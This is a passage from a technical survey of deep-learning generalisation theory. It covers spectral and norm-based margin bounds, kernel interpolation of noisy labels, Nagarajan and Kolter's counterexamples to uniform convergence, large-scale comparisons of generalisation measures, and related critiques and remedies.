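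To prove the bound, Bartlett and his co-authors replace each weight matrix with the nearest one from a finite list and track the resulting error, which each later layer multiplies by at most its spectral norm. They then bound the Rademacher complexity using the logarithm of the number of combinations of listed matrices. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017), by Behnam Neyshabur and three colleagues, proves a similar bound by adding random noise to the weights, small enough that it rarely changes the network's output by as much as the margin. This bound grows with the distance between the noisy network and a prior distribution. Bartlett and colleagues show that it is never tighter than theirs, ignoring logarithmic factors.

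The spectral bound does well on the randomisation test. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The raw margins looked similar, but after division by the network's spectral complexity they were clearly smaller for random labels. During training, the product of spectral norms kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but the product divided by the margin did not. The normalised margins also ordered the datasets sensibly, with MNIST far easier than CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100, which divides similar photographs into 100 classes, looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels.

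These comparisons concern only the relative sizes of normalised margins and give no numerical guarantee. The theorem also applies to any given network, so it does not explain why SGD should find one with large normalised margins, as Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge.

### Kernel machines that fit noisy labels

Kernel machines are a good place to test norm bounds, because the norm is unambiguous and one can compute the best solution directly. A kernel K(x, z) measures the similarity of two inputs. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is exp(−‖x − z‖²/(2τ²)) for a chosen width τ. The machine predicts with

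f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x), and its norm is given by ‖f‖² = Σ Σ αᵢαⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A kernel machine with a Gaussian kernel is a linear classifier in an infinite-dimensional space where every input has length 1. The linear bound also holds here, with ‖f‖ in place of Λ. If f equals the label, +1 or −1, at every training point, all margins are 1 and the bound adds 2‖f‖/√n.

Label noise can make ‖f‖ very large. For two training points 0.1τ apart, both with label +1, the smallest norm that fits them is about 1.0. Flipping one label raises this to about 20, because a smooth function needs a large norm to change from +1 to −1 over a short distance. If the points have opposite labels and are only 0.01τ apart, the norm is about 200. More data brings neighbours closer together, so the norm needed to fit the noise keeps growing.

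Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, turned this into a theorem. Suppose the inputs lie in a bounded region of D dimensions, and the Bayes error is above zero. Let f classify every training example correctly, with a margin above some fixed t > 0 on at least a fixed share of them. Then for the Gaussian kernel, with high probability,

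‖f‖ > a · exp(b · n^(1/D))

for positive constants a and b that depend on t. The margin condition prevents anyone from getting round the result by scaling f down.

The proof is simplest when every training margin is at least t, because the hinge loss max(0, t − y f(x)) is then zero on the whole training set. Where both labels are possible, no function can have margin t for both, so the expected hinge loss is at least 2t times the Bayes error, and the gap between training and expected loss stays above a positive constant. For functions with norm at most Q, the gap is also at most a small constant plus a multiple of √(V/n), where V is the fat-shattering dimension of this class of functions. V must therefore grow in proportion to n. For the Gaussian kernel, V is at most of order (ln Q)^D, so ln Q must grow at least as fast as n^(1/D).

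The argument itself uses uniform convergence to show that no function of moderate norm can fit the noise. Most bounds for kernel machines contain a power of ‖f‖ divided by a power of n, and these diverge as n grows. Some bounds depend only logarithmically on the norm, but according to Belkin and colleagues they do not cover exact interpolation, because they include an accuracy parameter that must stay above zero.

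In high dimensions, the theorem alone is not very informative at realistic sample sizes. With D = 50, increasing n from a thousand to a million raises n^(1/D) only from 1.15 to 1.32. Much of the argument therefore depends on the experiments.

In one experiment, Belkin and colleagues generated inputs with 50 coordinates, of which only the first differed between the classes, which barely overlapped. Changing 1% of the labels increased the norm of the fitted machines more than tenfold, while their test error stayed at the Bayes level and rose only slightly above it with 10% label noise. They then moved the classes closer together, so that the best possible predictor erred on about 15.9% of examples. Adding label noise now hardly changed the norm, since the data was already noisy, and the interpolating machine's error stayed within 5% of the Bayes error.

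Real data behaved the same way. On MNIST, whose labels are nearly free of noise, adding 1% label noise sharply increased the norm. On TIMIT, a set of speech sounds that even good systems often misclassify, adding 10% made little difference to the norm. On both datasets, test error rose by about as much as the best possible predictor's would. Across six real datasets without added noise, interpolating kernel machines were at or near the lowest test error, and stopping training early helped little.

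In the noisiest MNIST experiments, any bound based on training error must fall within a narrow range to be useful. With 80% of the labels replaced at random among ten classes, no predictor can do better than about 72% error, while random guessing gives 90%. The kernel machines had zero training error and still did well above chance on test data. A useful bound on the gap between their training and test error would have to fall between 0.72 and 0.90, so an extra factor of 1.3 in the constants would push even the tightest bound above 0.90.

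A comparison of two kernels suggests that how easily a kernel fits noise is also a poor guide to its test error. The Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖/τ), has a sharp peak where the Gaussian is smooth. On MNIST, the Laplacian kernel needed 4 passes over the data to fit the true labels and 7 to fit random ones, while the Gaussian needed 20 and 873. Their test errors were nearly the same, with or without label noise.

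The norm may still help to explain why these machines work. Infinitely many functions with finite norm fit the same data, and the usual algorithms find the one with the smallest norm. Belkin and colleagues think this choice matters, although they could not explain how. Their results count only against using the size of the norm to bound test error, not against comparing the norms of functions that fit the same dataset.

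### Bounds that grow with the sample

MNIST has very little label noise, so the problem might not affect neural networks trained on it. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured the spectral bounds on fully connected networks with 5 layers of 1,024 units. They trained each network using SGD with a batch size of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. Using the same stopping rule for every sample size made the networks comparable. It also let them set γ = 10 in the bounds, with at most 1% of training examples having a margin below γ.

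Test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), where n is the training set size. Both spectral bounds (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's and the PAC-Bayes version) rose at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data would reduce test error to about 37% of its original value and increase the bounds almost fivefold.

Two norms caused this growth. The product of the layers' spectral norms rose in proportion to n, which more than cancels the 1/√n in the bound. The distance between the final and initial weights rose at least as fast as n^0.4. Older bounds based on the number of weights are loose, but they fall as 1/√n. Using norms instead removed a large constant but introduced quantities that grow with n.

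The result depends on the setting, as the table shows. The last two columns give the factor by which each quantity changes when n grows tenfold, calculated from the fitted exponents.

| Setting | Test error | Bounds | Test error, 10 × data | Bounds, 10 × data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, batch size 1, γ = 10 | n^(−0.43) | n^0.68 | × 0.37 | × 4.8 |
| Same networks, γ = median margin | n^(−0.43) | n^0.48 | × 0.37 | × 3.0 |
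| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^(−0.35) | n^(−0.066) | × 0.45 | × 0.86 |
| Batch size 32 | n^(−0.44) | n^(−0.23) | × 0.36 | × 0.59 |

Using the median margin also weakens the guarantee, because half the training examples then count as errors. Changing the width of the 5-layer network did not help: the bounds still grew at least as fast as n^0.94 at width 128 and n^0.79 at width 2,000.

With larger batches of 32 examples, the bounds fell as n grew, but with only about half the exponent of the test error. At a fixed sample size of 16,384, smaller batches raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude while slightly lowering the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that noise in the individual updates moves the weights far from their starting point without changing the predictions much. Whether the bounds rise with n therefore depends on the training settings, but in every setting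 in the table they did not fall as fast as the test error.

Nagarajan and Kolter trained two networks from the same initial weights on independent samples, and found that the distance between them also grew with n. Even when two networks were trained on the same dataset in different orders, the distance between them grew about as fast. This suggests that the bounds can't be fixed by centring the ball on a typical trained solution instead of the initial weights, because training doesn't reliably end near one such solution.

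Margin bounds might also be loose because networks inflate their scores in small bumps around the training points, which would make training margins large even though the boundary between classes is simple. This problem would be specific to margins, but the measurements suggest that its effect is limited. The difference between the average training and test margins fell as n^(−0.33), somewhat more slowly than the test error but still much better than the bounds. The same paper therefore attributes the looseness to uniform convergence itself, and proves that two-sided bounds must fail for specially constructed examples.

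According to Nagarajan and Kolter, a bound that explains generalisation should be small, apply to the unmodified network that SGD produced, and track the real generalisation gap as width, depth, sample size and label noise change. In 2019, they knew of no bound that met all these requirements.

### Comparing measures across thousands of networks

Each of these tests examined a few measures on a few kinds of network. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They varied batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. They trained each network until its loss reached a fixed threshold, and computed 40 complexity measures for each.

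They scored each measure by how well it ranked the networks, using Kendall's rank correlation. Over all pairs of networks, this is 1 if the network with the higher complexity always has the larger generalisation gap, −1 if it always has the smaller gap, and 0 if there is no relation. But a measure based only on depth, and otherwise random, would still score well, at 0.362. So they also computed the correlation within groups of networks that differed in a single setting, and averaged the results over the seven settings. The depth measure then scored only 0.11.

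Many norm-based measures correlated negatively with the generalisation gap, especially when training involved more randomness. The bound based on the product of spectral norms had a very strong negative correlation, so networks that it ranked as more complex tended to generalise better. Sharpness measures, which record how much the training loss rises when one perturbs the weights, did best overall. Some measures of the training process, such as optimisation speed and gradient noise, were also predictive.

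This result need not contradict the AlexNet experiment, where the spectral measure tracked the gap well, because that experiment compared true with random labels, which changes the task. Jiang and colleagues warn that this kind of comparison can mislead because it creates differences that do not arise in normal use. A measure may reflect how hard the labels are to fit and still be useless for choosing between two networks trained on the same labels.

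Averages can also hide failures, so Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues looked at the worst cases in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020). They wanted a measure whose predictions held in every environment, meaning every combination of the other settings, and ran 1,600,000 ranking evaluations of 24 measures. They left out environments where the differences in test error were mostly too small to distinguish from sampling noise. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one of the remaining environments.

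Most of the measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set. This seems to conflict with the rising bounds on MNIST, but the training settings may explain the difference, since batch size mattered so much there. A measure can also predict the direction of the effect correctly without falling at the right rate.

### Limits on bounds that ignore the algorithm

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that no measure based only on the training set, the learned predictor and the hypothesis class can be accurate for every algorithm and every distribution. The failures might still reflect a poor choice of measures, but a better one would have to use other information or be accurate only for some algorithms or distributions.

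Suppose the class has VC dimension d, and n is at most d/2. The setting is the one from the proof that no algorithm can learn a class of infinite VC dimension: inputs drawn uniformly from d points that the class shatters, with all 2^d labellings equally likely to be the true one. Now consider a sample and a predictor h that fits it perfectly. There are two ways this could have come about:

- An algorithm favours h whenever h fits the sample, and h happens to be the true labelling. The test error is 0.
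- An algorithm picked h arbitrarily from the many predictors that fit. As in that proof, the test error is then at least about one quarter.

The measure is computed from the same sample and the same h in both scenarios, so its value is the same, and it must be off by at least about 1/8 in one of them. The theorem shows that, in at least one scenario, the error is at least (d − n)/(4d), up to a vanishing term, in about half of all cases. If a network can fit any labelling of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the result applies to samples of up to 25,000 drawn from those images.

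Letting the measure depend on which algorithm produced h removes this ambiguity, but another remains. Gastpar and colleagues prove that an algorithm which learns some distributions well, in a setting where no algorithm can learn them all, will often have a test error that nobody can estimate from the training set. Their clearest example uses linear functions in arithmetic modulo 11. Any two of these functions agree on exactly 1/11 of the inputs, so a learned function has a test error of either 0 or 10/11. Suppose the algorithm prefers a certain subset of the functions and the sample fits a function in that subset. The true function may be that one, or one outside the subset that gives the same labels on the sample. Any estimate is then off by at least 0.45 in more than 40% of cases, while a coin flip between 0 and 10/11 would be wrong in half of them.

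Neither result applies to a held-out test set, because it uses data that training did not. The theorems also leave open whether a particular bound is tight for a particular network on photographs, since they count distributions in which the labels are unrelated to the images. Gastpar and colleagues say it is debatable whether the published norm bounds fall under the theorem and whether a bound needs to be tight everywhere. They advise anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterised predictors to say for which distributions or which algorithms they expect it to be tight.

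### Bounds from 2026

One way to account for the training algorithm is to bound the generalisation gap only over the weights that training visits. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026) describe a family of such bounds in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*. Most are the square root of a fraction whose denominator contains n. The numerator adds the geometric complexity of the path that training takes through weight space to a term for how strongly that path depends on the data. The dependence term is intractable for practical optimisers, so the newest results assume instead that the path is stable when a few training examples change. Nagarajan and Kolter's proof covers two-sided bounds in particular examples, so the survey overstates their result when it says they proved every uniform bound over a fixed set of networks vacuous in deep learning.

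A uniform bound over a fixed class can in fact be below 1 for a very wide network. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, consider networks with a single hidden layer. They assume that the activation function has a bounded slope and that the loss is bounded and changes at a limited rate. For a network with one output, their bound depends mainly on

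κ = Σ |vⱼ| · ‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖

where wⱼ and wⱼ⁰ are the final and initial weights entering hidden unit j, and vⱼ is the weight on its output. For inputs of length 1, the bound on the gap is of order κ/√n, plus a term that depends on the initial hidden layer and the usual term for the failure probability. The width of the layer enters κ only through the sum, and otherwise through a logarithm.

Earlier bounds of this type multiplied the total distance that the hidden weights moved by the total size of the output weights. That product is never smaller than κ and can be far larger. If every |vⱼ| is 1/√m, where m is the number of hidden units, and only one unit moves, the product is √m times κ, or 512 times κ for the widest networks in the experiments.

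Lei and Xie tested the bound on telling the digit 1 from 7 in MNIST, with 13,007 examples, and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, with 10,000. The networks had 64 to 262,144 hidden units, and the widest had more than 200 million weights. With all constants included, the bound stayed below 1 at every width and hardly changed as the networks grew. None of the seven or more earlier bounds they computed, including the spectral ones, did so in all settings.

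This is progress on two of the requirements that Nagarajan and Kolter set, numerical size and dependence on width, for an unmodified network trained by SGD. The guarantee is still weak, because on a two-class task a bound between 0.5 and 1 does not guarantee better performance than guessing. Training also stopped once the training error fell below 0.1, or after at most 20 passes on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10, so the networks did not have to interpolate. The experiments varied the width but not the number of training examples or the share of random labels, the two changes that had revealed the failures of the earlier norm bounds.

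## Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier and two-sphere network

Many of the large gaps described so far belong to predictors that the algorithm would never output on the given data. For instance, SGD does not produce a network that has memorised random labels when it trains on correctly labelled photographs. An obvious fix is to restrict the class to the predictors that the algorithm outputs on typical samples from the true distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed examples in which even this class has no useful two-sided bound, although there is no label noise and every predictor in the class has a test error close to zero.

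### The smallest class that still gives a guarantee

An ordinary uniform-convergence bound of ε holds with probability at least 1 − δ if there is a set G of samples, with total probability at least 1 − δ, such that every predictor in the class F has a test error within ε of its error on every sample in G. Nagarajan and Kolter keep this definition but replace F with the predictors that the algorithm outputs on the samples in G.

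Write A(S) for the predictor that the algorithm produces from sample S, and R̂_T for the average loss on sample T. The tightest algorithm-dependent uniform-convergence bound is the smallest ε for which some G of probability at least 1 − δ satisfies

|R(A(S)) − R̂_T(A(S))| ≤ ε for all S and T in G

We can choose G using full knowledge of the distribution and the algorithm, so any two-sided uniform bound for the algorithm must be at least as large as this one. We cannot shrink the class further, because removing A(S) for some S in G would leave a learner who drew S with no guarantee.

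The condition involves two samples, S and T. A learner who draws S needs it to hold only for T = S. Uniform convergence also requires the error of A(S) on every other sample in G to be close to its test error, and this extra requirement fails.

### A linear classifier with a million noise dimensions

Each input has a signal part x₁ with K coordinates and a noise part x₂ with D coordinates, where K is small and D is much larger than n. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, so the signal alone determines the label. Each noise coordinate is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 32/D, which makes the squared length of x₂ close to 32.

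The classifier predicts the sign of h(x) = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. It starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step per training example, with learning rate 1, to increase y h(x). The learned weights are then

w₁ = 2nu and w₂ = Σ yᵢ x₂⁽ⁱ⁾

where x₂⁽ⁱ⁾ is the noise part of the i-th training input. A reviewer of Nagarajan and Kolter's paper pointed out that this is basically the perceptron, a classic algorithm from the 1950s, except that it also updates the weights after correct predictions.

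A prediction is correct when the score y h(x) is positive. With n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the scores are as follows.

| Input | Signal contribution | Noise contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training input | 4 | 32, give or take 1 | about 36 |
| Training input with its noise negated | 4 | −32, give or take 1 | about −28 |

The signal contributes 2nu · 2u = 4n‖u‖² = 4 to every score. On a new input, the noise contributes a sum of n independent products, each with standard deviation 32/√D, so the sum has standard deviation 32√(n/D), or 1.01. The classifier errs only if this sum falls below −4, which gives a test error of about 0.004%.

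On a training input, one of the n terms in w₂ is that input's own noise vector, which contributes its squared length, about 32. The other 999 terms again contribute a random amount of about 1. If we replace x₂ by −x₂ and leave the signal and label alone, the 32 becomes −32, and the other terms would have to contribute 28 standard deviations for the prediction to be correct. The classifier therefore gets the entire training set S right and, with overwhelming probability, gets every point wrong in S′, the set we get by negating all the noise in S.

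Gaussian noise has the same distribution after negation, so S′ was as likely to be drawn as S. Someone who saw only the two datasets could not tell which one the classifier was trained on.

The norm bound for linear classifiers gives no useful guarantee here. The weight vector has length about √(4n + 32n) = 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7, and nearly all training margins exceed 32. The bound adds about 2 to the training error. More data does not reduce this amount, because the √n in the norm cancels the √n in the denominator.

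### Why the bad datasets cannot be discarded

Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem holds for any δ below 1/4 when the number of noise dimensions, D, is at least on the order of both n ln(n/δ) and n ln(1/ε). The generalisation gap is then at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, but the tightest algorithm-dependent uniform-convergence bound is at least 1 − ε. The constants in their proof require more than ten million noise dimensions for 1,000 examples, though the direct calculation above shows that one million is enough.

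To prove the lower bound, take any set G of probability at least 1 − δ, draw a sample S and form S′. Each of four events has probability at most δ:

1. S is outside G.
2. S′ is outside G. This has the same probability as the first event, because S′ has the same distribution as S.
3. The test error of A(S) exceeds ε.
4. A(S) classifies some point of S′ correctly.

Since 4δ is below 1, some sample S avoids all four. For that sample, A(S) belongs to the class and S′ belongs to G. A(S) has error 1 on S′ and at most ε on fresh data, so the bound must be at least 1 − ε.

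A bound may exclude a share δ of all samples, and any single S′ has probability zero, so a guarantee for A(S) alone could exclude S′ without using any of that share. But different samples produce different predictors with different bad datasets, and the same G has to work for all of them. Samples come in pairs, S and S′, and each is a bad dataset for the predictor trained on the other. To avoid every such pair, G would have to leave out at least one member of each, so the omitted samples would have at least half of the total probability.

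With δ = 0.05, at least 90% of samples lie in G together with their noise-negated copies, so two-sided bounds whose size varies between predictors also fail. Such a bound's value for A(S) must be valid on every sample in G, including S′, so it is close to 1 for most predictors the algorithm outputs. Using a margin loss does not help either. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that, for any margin γ, the margin-based training error plus the tightest bound cannot stay below one half with probability 1 − δ.

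The failure depends on having many more noise dimensions than examples. Linear classifiers in a fixed number of dimensions have a finite VC dimension, so uniform convergence holds again once n is much larger than D. Oddly, more data makes the classifier in this example worse. With the same D and 10,000 examples, the noise contribution has a standard deviation of 3.2, and the test error rises to about 11%. Nagarajan and Kolter regard this as an artefact of a task in which the learner finds the signal direction exactly. If the learner had to estimate that direction, it would make an additional error of order √(K/n). This error would fall with n and would outweigh the error from the noise, provided that D is much larger than n ln(n/K).

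A second theorem in the paper needs far fewer noise dimensions. It concerns an infinitely wide network with exponential activations, in which training changes only the output weights. The number of noise coordinates D then has to grow only as fast as ln n. After one gradient step per example, the network's output at an input z is

h(z) = Σ yᵢ exp(‖(z + xᵢ)/2‖²)

In this version the signal has squared length D/4 and the noise about D. At a new input, each training example of the same class contributes about e^(0.75D) and each example of the other class about e^(0.5D), so the classifier predicts the right class. The bad dataset reverses the signal and label of every training example but keeps its noise. At each altered point, the original example contributes about e^D in favour of the old label. This outweighs all the other examples combined, which contribute about e^(0.75D) each, once e^(0.25D)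 is much larger than n.

### A network on two spheres

The linear example has separate noise coordinates, which real images do not. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore also trained an ordinary ReLU network on a task without such coordinates. The inputs have 1,000 dimensions. One class is distributed uniformly on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.1 with the same centre. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units, using SGD with batches of 64, until it classified 99% of the training data with a margin of at least 10. As the number of training examples, n, grew from about 4,000 to about 65,000, test error fell roughly as n^(−0.5).

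To build the bad dataset, Nagarajan and Kolter moved every training point along its radius to the other sphere and flipped its label. The new dataset again has the same distribution as a fresh sample. The network misclassified every projected point at every sample size, although it was not trained to do so. The proof for the linear classifier therefore also applies here, with measured errors in place of calculated ones.

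The argument depends on the projected points being, as a set, just as typical of the distribution as the training points. Ordinary adversarial examples would not be enough, because they need not look like a random sample from the distribution, and a bound could then exclude them all with little loss.

Plots of two-dimensional slices show how the network can be so accurate and still fail on the projected set. The boundary between the classes usually runs between the spheres near a random new point, but near a training point it bends away far enough that both spheres lie on the same side of it. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that in overparameterized deep networks generally, SGD finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many small fluctuations whose positions depend on the training sample. The simple large-scale shape would explain the low test error, and the fluctuations would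 make uniform convergence fail. If so, bounds for compressed networks, or for networks with noise in their weights, may succeed because the compression or noise suppresses the fluctuations. Interpolating nearest-neighbour rules have a similar structure, with tiny patches of error around mislabelled examples, but the network's fluctuations appear without any label noise.

The sphere result depends on the outer sphere's radius. When the radius was 2 instead of 1.1, the network classified both the test data and the projected points perfectly. The result also requires the network to be wide enough, or the inputs to have enough dimensions, relative to the number of examples. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest informally that the boundary may still have small fluctuations at radius 2, and that one could find a bad dataset on two other spheres closer to the boundary. Such a dataset would count against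 bounds that must hold for a whole family of distributions, as practical bounds do, but not against the tightest bound for this distribution.

One reviewer doubted that the counterexamples resemble real networks, because the linear classifier has much larger scores on its training data (36) than on new data (4). On MNIST, the difference between average training and test margins shrinks as the training set grows. Nagarajan and Kolter replied that their proof does not use the difference in scores. In the sphere experiment, the difference in margins also shrinks with more data, though more slowly than on MNIST.

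### Bounds in one direction, and PAC-Bayes

In all these examples, the error on the bad dataset is higher than the test error, which a one-sided bound allows. On the class of predictors that the linear algorithm outputs, a one-sided bound of ε holds trivially, because every test error in the class is at most ε. Using this bound to explain generalisation would be circular, since it assumes the low test errors it should explain, but it shows that the theorem does not rule out one-sided bounds.

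Most standard tools bound the gap between training and test error in both directions. For example, reversing all the random signs leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged, so Rademacher complexity also limits how far training error can exceed test error. It must therefore be large in these examples. Nagarajan and Kolter knew of no easy way to make such tools one-sided. For minimum-norm regression, researchers later tried one-sided bounds that cover only the predictors with zero training error.

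PAC-Bayes bounds are usually one-sided as well, so the paper treats them separately. They concern a distribution Q over predictors, such as a trained network with random noise in its weights, and a prior P fixed before seeing the data. Let a be the average error of predictors drawn from Q on the sample, and b their average test error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2n/δ))/(n − 1)

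where KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P. The left-hand side is large whenever a and b are far apart, in either direction. If Q errs on all of a bad dataset but has a test error of 1%, the left-hand side is ln 100, or about 4.6. The right-hand side does not depend on the sample, so it must be at least 4.6 on the real training set too, where it gives a vacuous bound.

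A guarantee for Q must still be converted into one for a single network h, and Nagarajan and Kolter analysed two common methods of doing this. The first adds the changes in training and test error caused by replacing h with Q. In the linear example, the resulting bound cannot fall below about 0.22, however small the test error is. The second keeps the noise small enough for the margin to absorb, and its bound stays close to 1. They describe PAC-Bayes bounds as nearly vacuous in these settings. That is too strong for the first method, because a guarantee of 22% error on two balanced classes would be informative, although it could not explain a test error of 0.004%. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that no other method would avoid the problem, but they did not prove it, and their results do not cover bounds on Q itself.

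### Regularisation and surrogate predictors

Another reviewer called the construction "a bit of a 'straw man'" because it uses no regularisation. The reviewer later withdrew much of the objection, since networks commonly generalise without regularisation, but still asked whether a very small penalty would restore uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter say their results do not rule this out for training with weight decay.

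In the linear example, weight decay would not change the predictions. Subtracting (λ/2)‖w‖² from the objective Σ yᵢ h(xᵢ) gives a maximum at w = (1/λ) Σ yᵢ xᵢ, which is the original weight vector multiplied by a constant, so it has the same bad datasets. Removing small weights does help. With a single signal coordinate, the signal weight is about 63 in size, while the noise weights are typically about 0.2. Dropping every weight smaller than 1 in size almost always leaves a classifier with one weight, which can make only two sets of predictions, depending on that weight's sign. For a class of two predictors, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the two-sided bound is 0.047.

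Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that a modified classifier without the noise weights has a good bound. They argue that it does not fully explain the original classifier, and that their theorem prevents anyone from extending the bound to it. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that uniform convergence fails for the original but use it for part of the explanation. For a learned predictor h and any surrogate Q, they write

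R(h) − R̂(h) = [R(h) − R(Q)] + [R(Q) − R̂(Q)] + [R̂(Q) − R̂(h)]

Uniform convergence needs to bound only the middle bracket, and other arguments can bound the other two. In the linear example, with the one-weight classifier as Q, the middle bracket is at most 0.047. The first is 0.00004 by the Gaussian calculation, and the last is zero because both classifiers fit the training data perfectly. The original classifier therefore has a test error below 5%. This does not contradict the theorem, because the Gaussian calculation applies only to new inputs, whose noise is independent of the weights.

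Negrea and colleagues give a similar example using strings of bits. The label depends on whether a string has more ones or zeros, so flipping every bit flips the label (an odd number of bits avoids ties). The learned predictor is correct everywhere except on the flipped copies of its training inputs. With 41-bit strings and 1,000 training examples, its test error is below one in a billion, but it gets every point in the flipped dataset wrong unless the sample contains both a string and its flipped copy.

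Their surrogate discards the first k bits of each training input. For every new prediction, it redraws those bits at random and applies the predictor that training with the new bits would have produced. This leaves the average test error unchanged. On a reversed training input, the surrogate is wrong only if the redrawn bits match the original ones, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. Discarding slightly more than log₂ n bits is enough to restore uniform convergence. With k = 20 in the example, their formula bounds the expected generalisation gap of the original predictor at about 0.007, whereas a two-sided uniform bound for the original class would be nearly 1.

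The result depends on choosing a good surrogate. One that retains no information about the sample satisfies uniform convergence trivially, but its training error equals the expected test error we set out to bound. If the surrogate retains all of the information, it is just the original predictor. Negrea and colleagues find useful surrogates for the bit strings and for least-squares regression, but neither of these is a neural network.

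### The role of the output bias

The two-sphere example has a simple explanation. In *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021) studied ReLU networks in the limit of infinitely wide layers. In this limit, training a network with squared error is equivalent to regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel. Their networks had a bias (a constant added to a unit's sum) only at the output.

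Doubling the input of a ReLU network without biases doubles its output, so the output has the same sign all along a ray from the centre and the network cannot separate the spheres. With an output bias c, the output at distance r from the centre is c + gr, where the slope g depends on the direction but c does not.

Suppose the network fits the labels exactly, with +1 on the inner sphere and −1 on the outer.

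- At an inner training point, c + g = 1. Moving the point out to radius 1.1 gives c + 1.1(1 − c) = 1.1 − 0.1c, which has the wrong sign until c exceeds 11.
- At an outer training point, c + 1.1g = −1. Moving the point in to radius 1 gives (0.1c − 1)/1.1, which has the wrong sign until c exceeds 10.

The accuracy on the projected points can therefore take only three values: 0, the share of points that started on the outer sphere, and 1. Bachmann and colleagues proved this and, using spheres in 100 dimensions, observed the jumps at the predicted sample sizes. The constant c grows with the amount of data and, by their analysis of the average kernel, approaches 21, its value in the rule 21 − 20r, which uses only the radius. With an outer radius of 2, c has to exceed only 2, which fits Nagarajan and Kolter's finding that the effect disappears at that radius.

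A larger initial output bias raises c without more data, up to a ceiling that depends on the sample. In the experiments, the larger bias removed the effect completely and improved test accuracy, both in the infinite-width limit and in a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from combining a dataset in which only the radius matters with networks that rely mainly on direction, and that it does not carry over directly to other datasets.

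This weakens the two-sphere example as evidence about networks trained on photographs, but it doesn't affect the theorem for linear classifiers. Classifying the projected points correctly rules out only one kind of bad dataset and doesn't prove that a uniform bound holds. The same paper also tested splitting a network into a clean part and a noisy part. The component of the kernel predictor most closely aligned with the labels had perfect training and test accuracy on its own, but it still misclassified projected points when the sample was small. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) extends the failure of uniform convergence to max-margin classifiers, which separate the training data with the largest possible margin.

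### Wider readings, and stability

Some later work draws broader conclusions than the theorem supports. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, cite the theorem as a strong argument that no method based on uniform convergence is likely to explain deep learning. Nagarajan's own thesis limits the claim to "some example overparameterized settings". Leroux and colleagues also overstate the theorem's scope, and they wrongly explain the theorem by saying that every fixed set of networks contains some that memorise random noise, which is the argument from random labels. In Nagarajan and Kolter's examples, every predictor in the class has a low test error. A fixed set can also be very small, like the class of two one-weight classifiers.

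Chatterjee and Zielinski turn to algorithmic stability instead. They argue that gradient descent generalises when different examples have similar gradients, because removing one example then hardly changes the outcome. In their toy dataset, each of the four training examples has its own feature, and all four share one more. The average gradient is four times as strong for the shared feature as for each individual feature. After training, the shared feature has a weight of 0.8 and each individual feature has a weight of 0.2, so the model can correctly predict the sign of a held-out example from the shared feature alone.

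The same reasoning applies to Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, where all 1,000 examples push the signal weights in the same direction but push the noise weights in unrelated directions. Deleting one example changes the score of a new input by about 0.03, compared with a typical score of 4, so the probability that the prediction changes is about four in a million. Taking this probability as q and n = 1,000, the bound of 1/n + 6q on the mean squared error of the leave-one-out estimate, from the section on nearest-neighbour rules, gives a root-mean-square error of at most 0.032. Uniform stability is too strong a condition even here, because deleting a training example changes the score of its noise-negated copy from about −28 to about 4.

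## Least-squares regression with more parameters than data

Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier spreads what it memorises over a million noise coordinates, so the memorised data barely affects new predictions. Least-squares regression can spread out the label noise it fits in the same way. Its solution has a formula, so theorists can calculate the test error directly, without first bounding the gap between test and training error.

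Suppose each example has p features, collected in a vector x, and a real-valued label

y = w*·x + ε

where w* is an unknown weight vector and the noise ε is independent of x, with mean 0 and variance σ². The loss is the squared error. Even w* has a test error of σ², so the useful measure of a learned vector w is its excess risk, the test error minus σ². It equals the average of (w·x − w*·x)² over new inputs.

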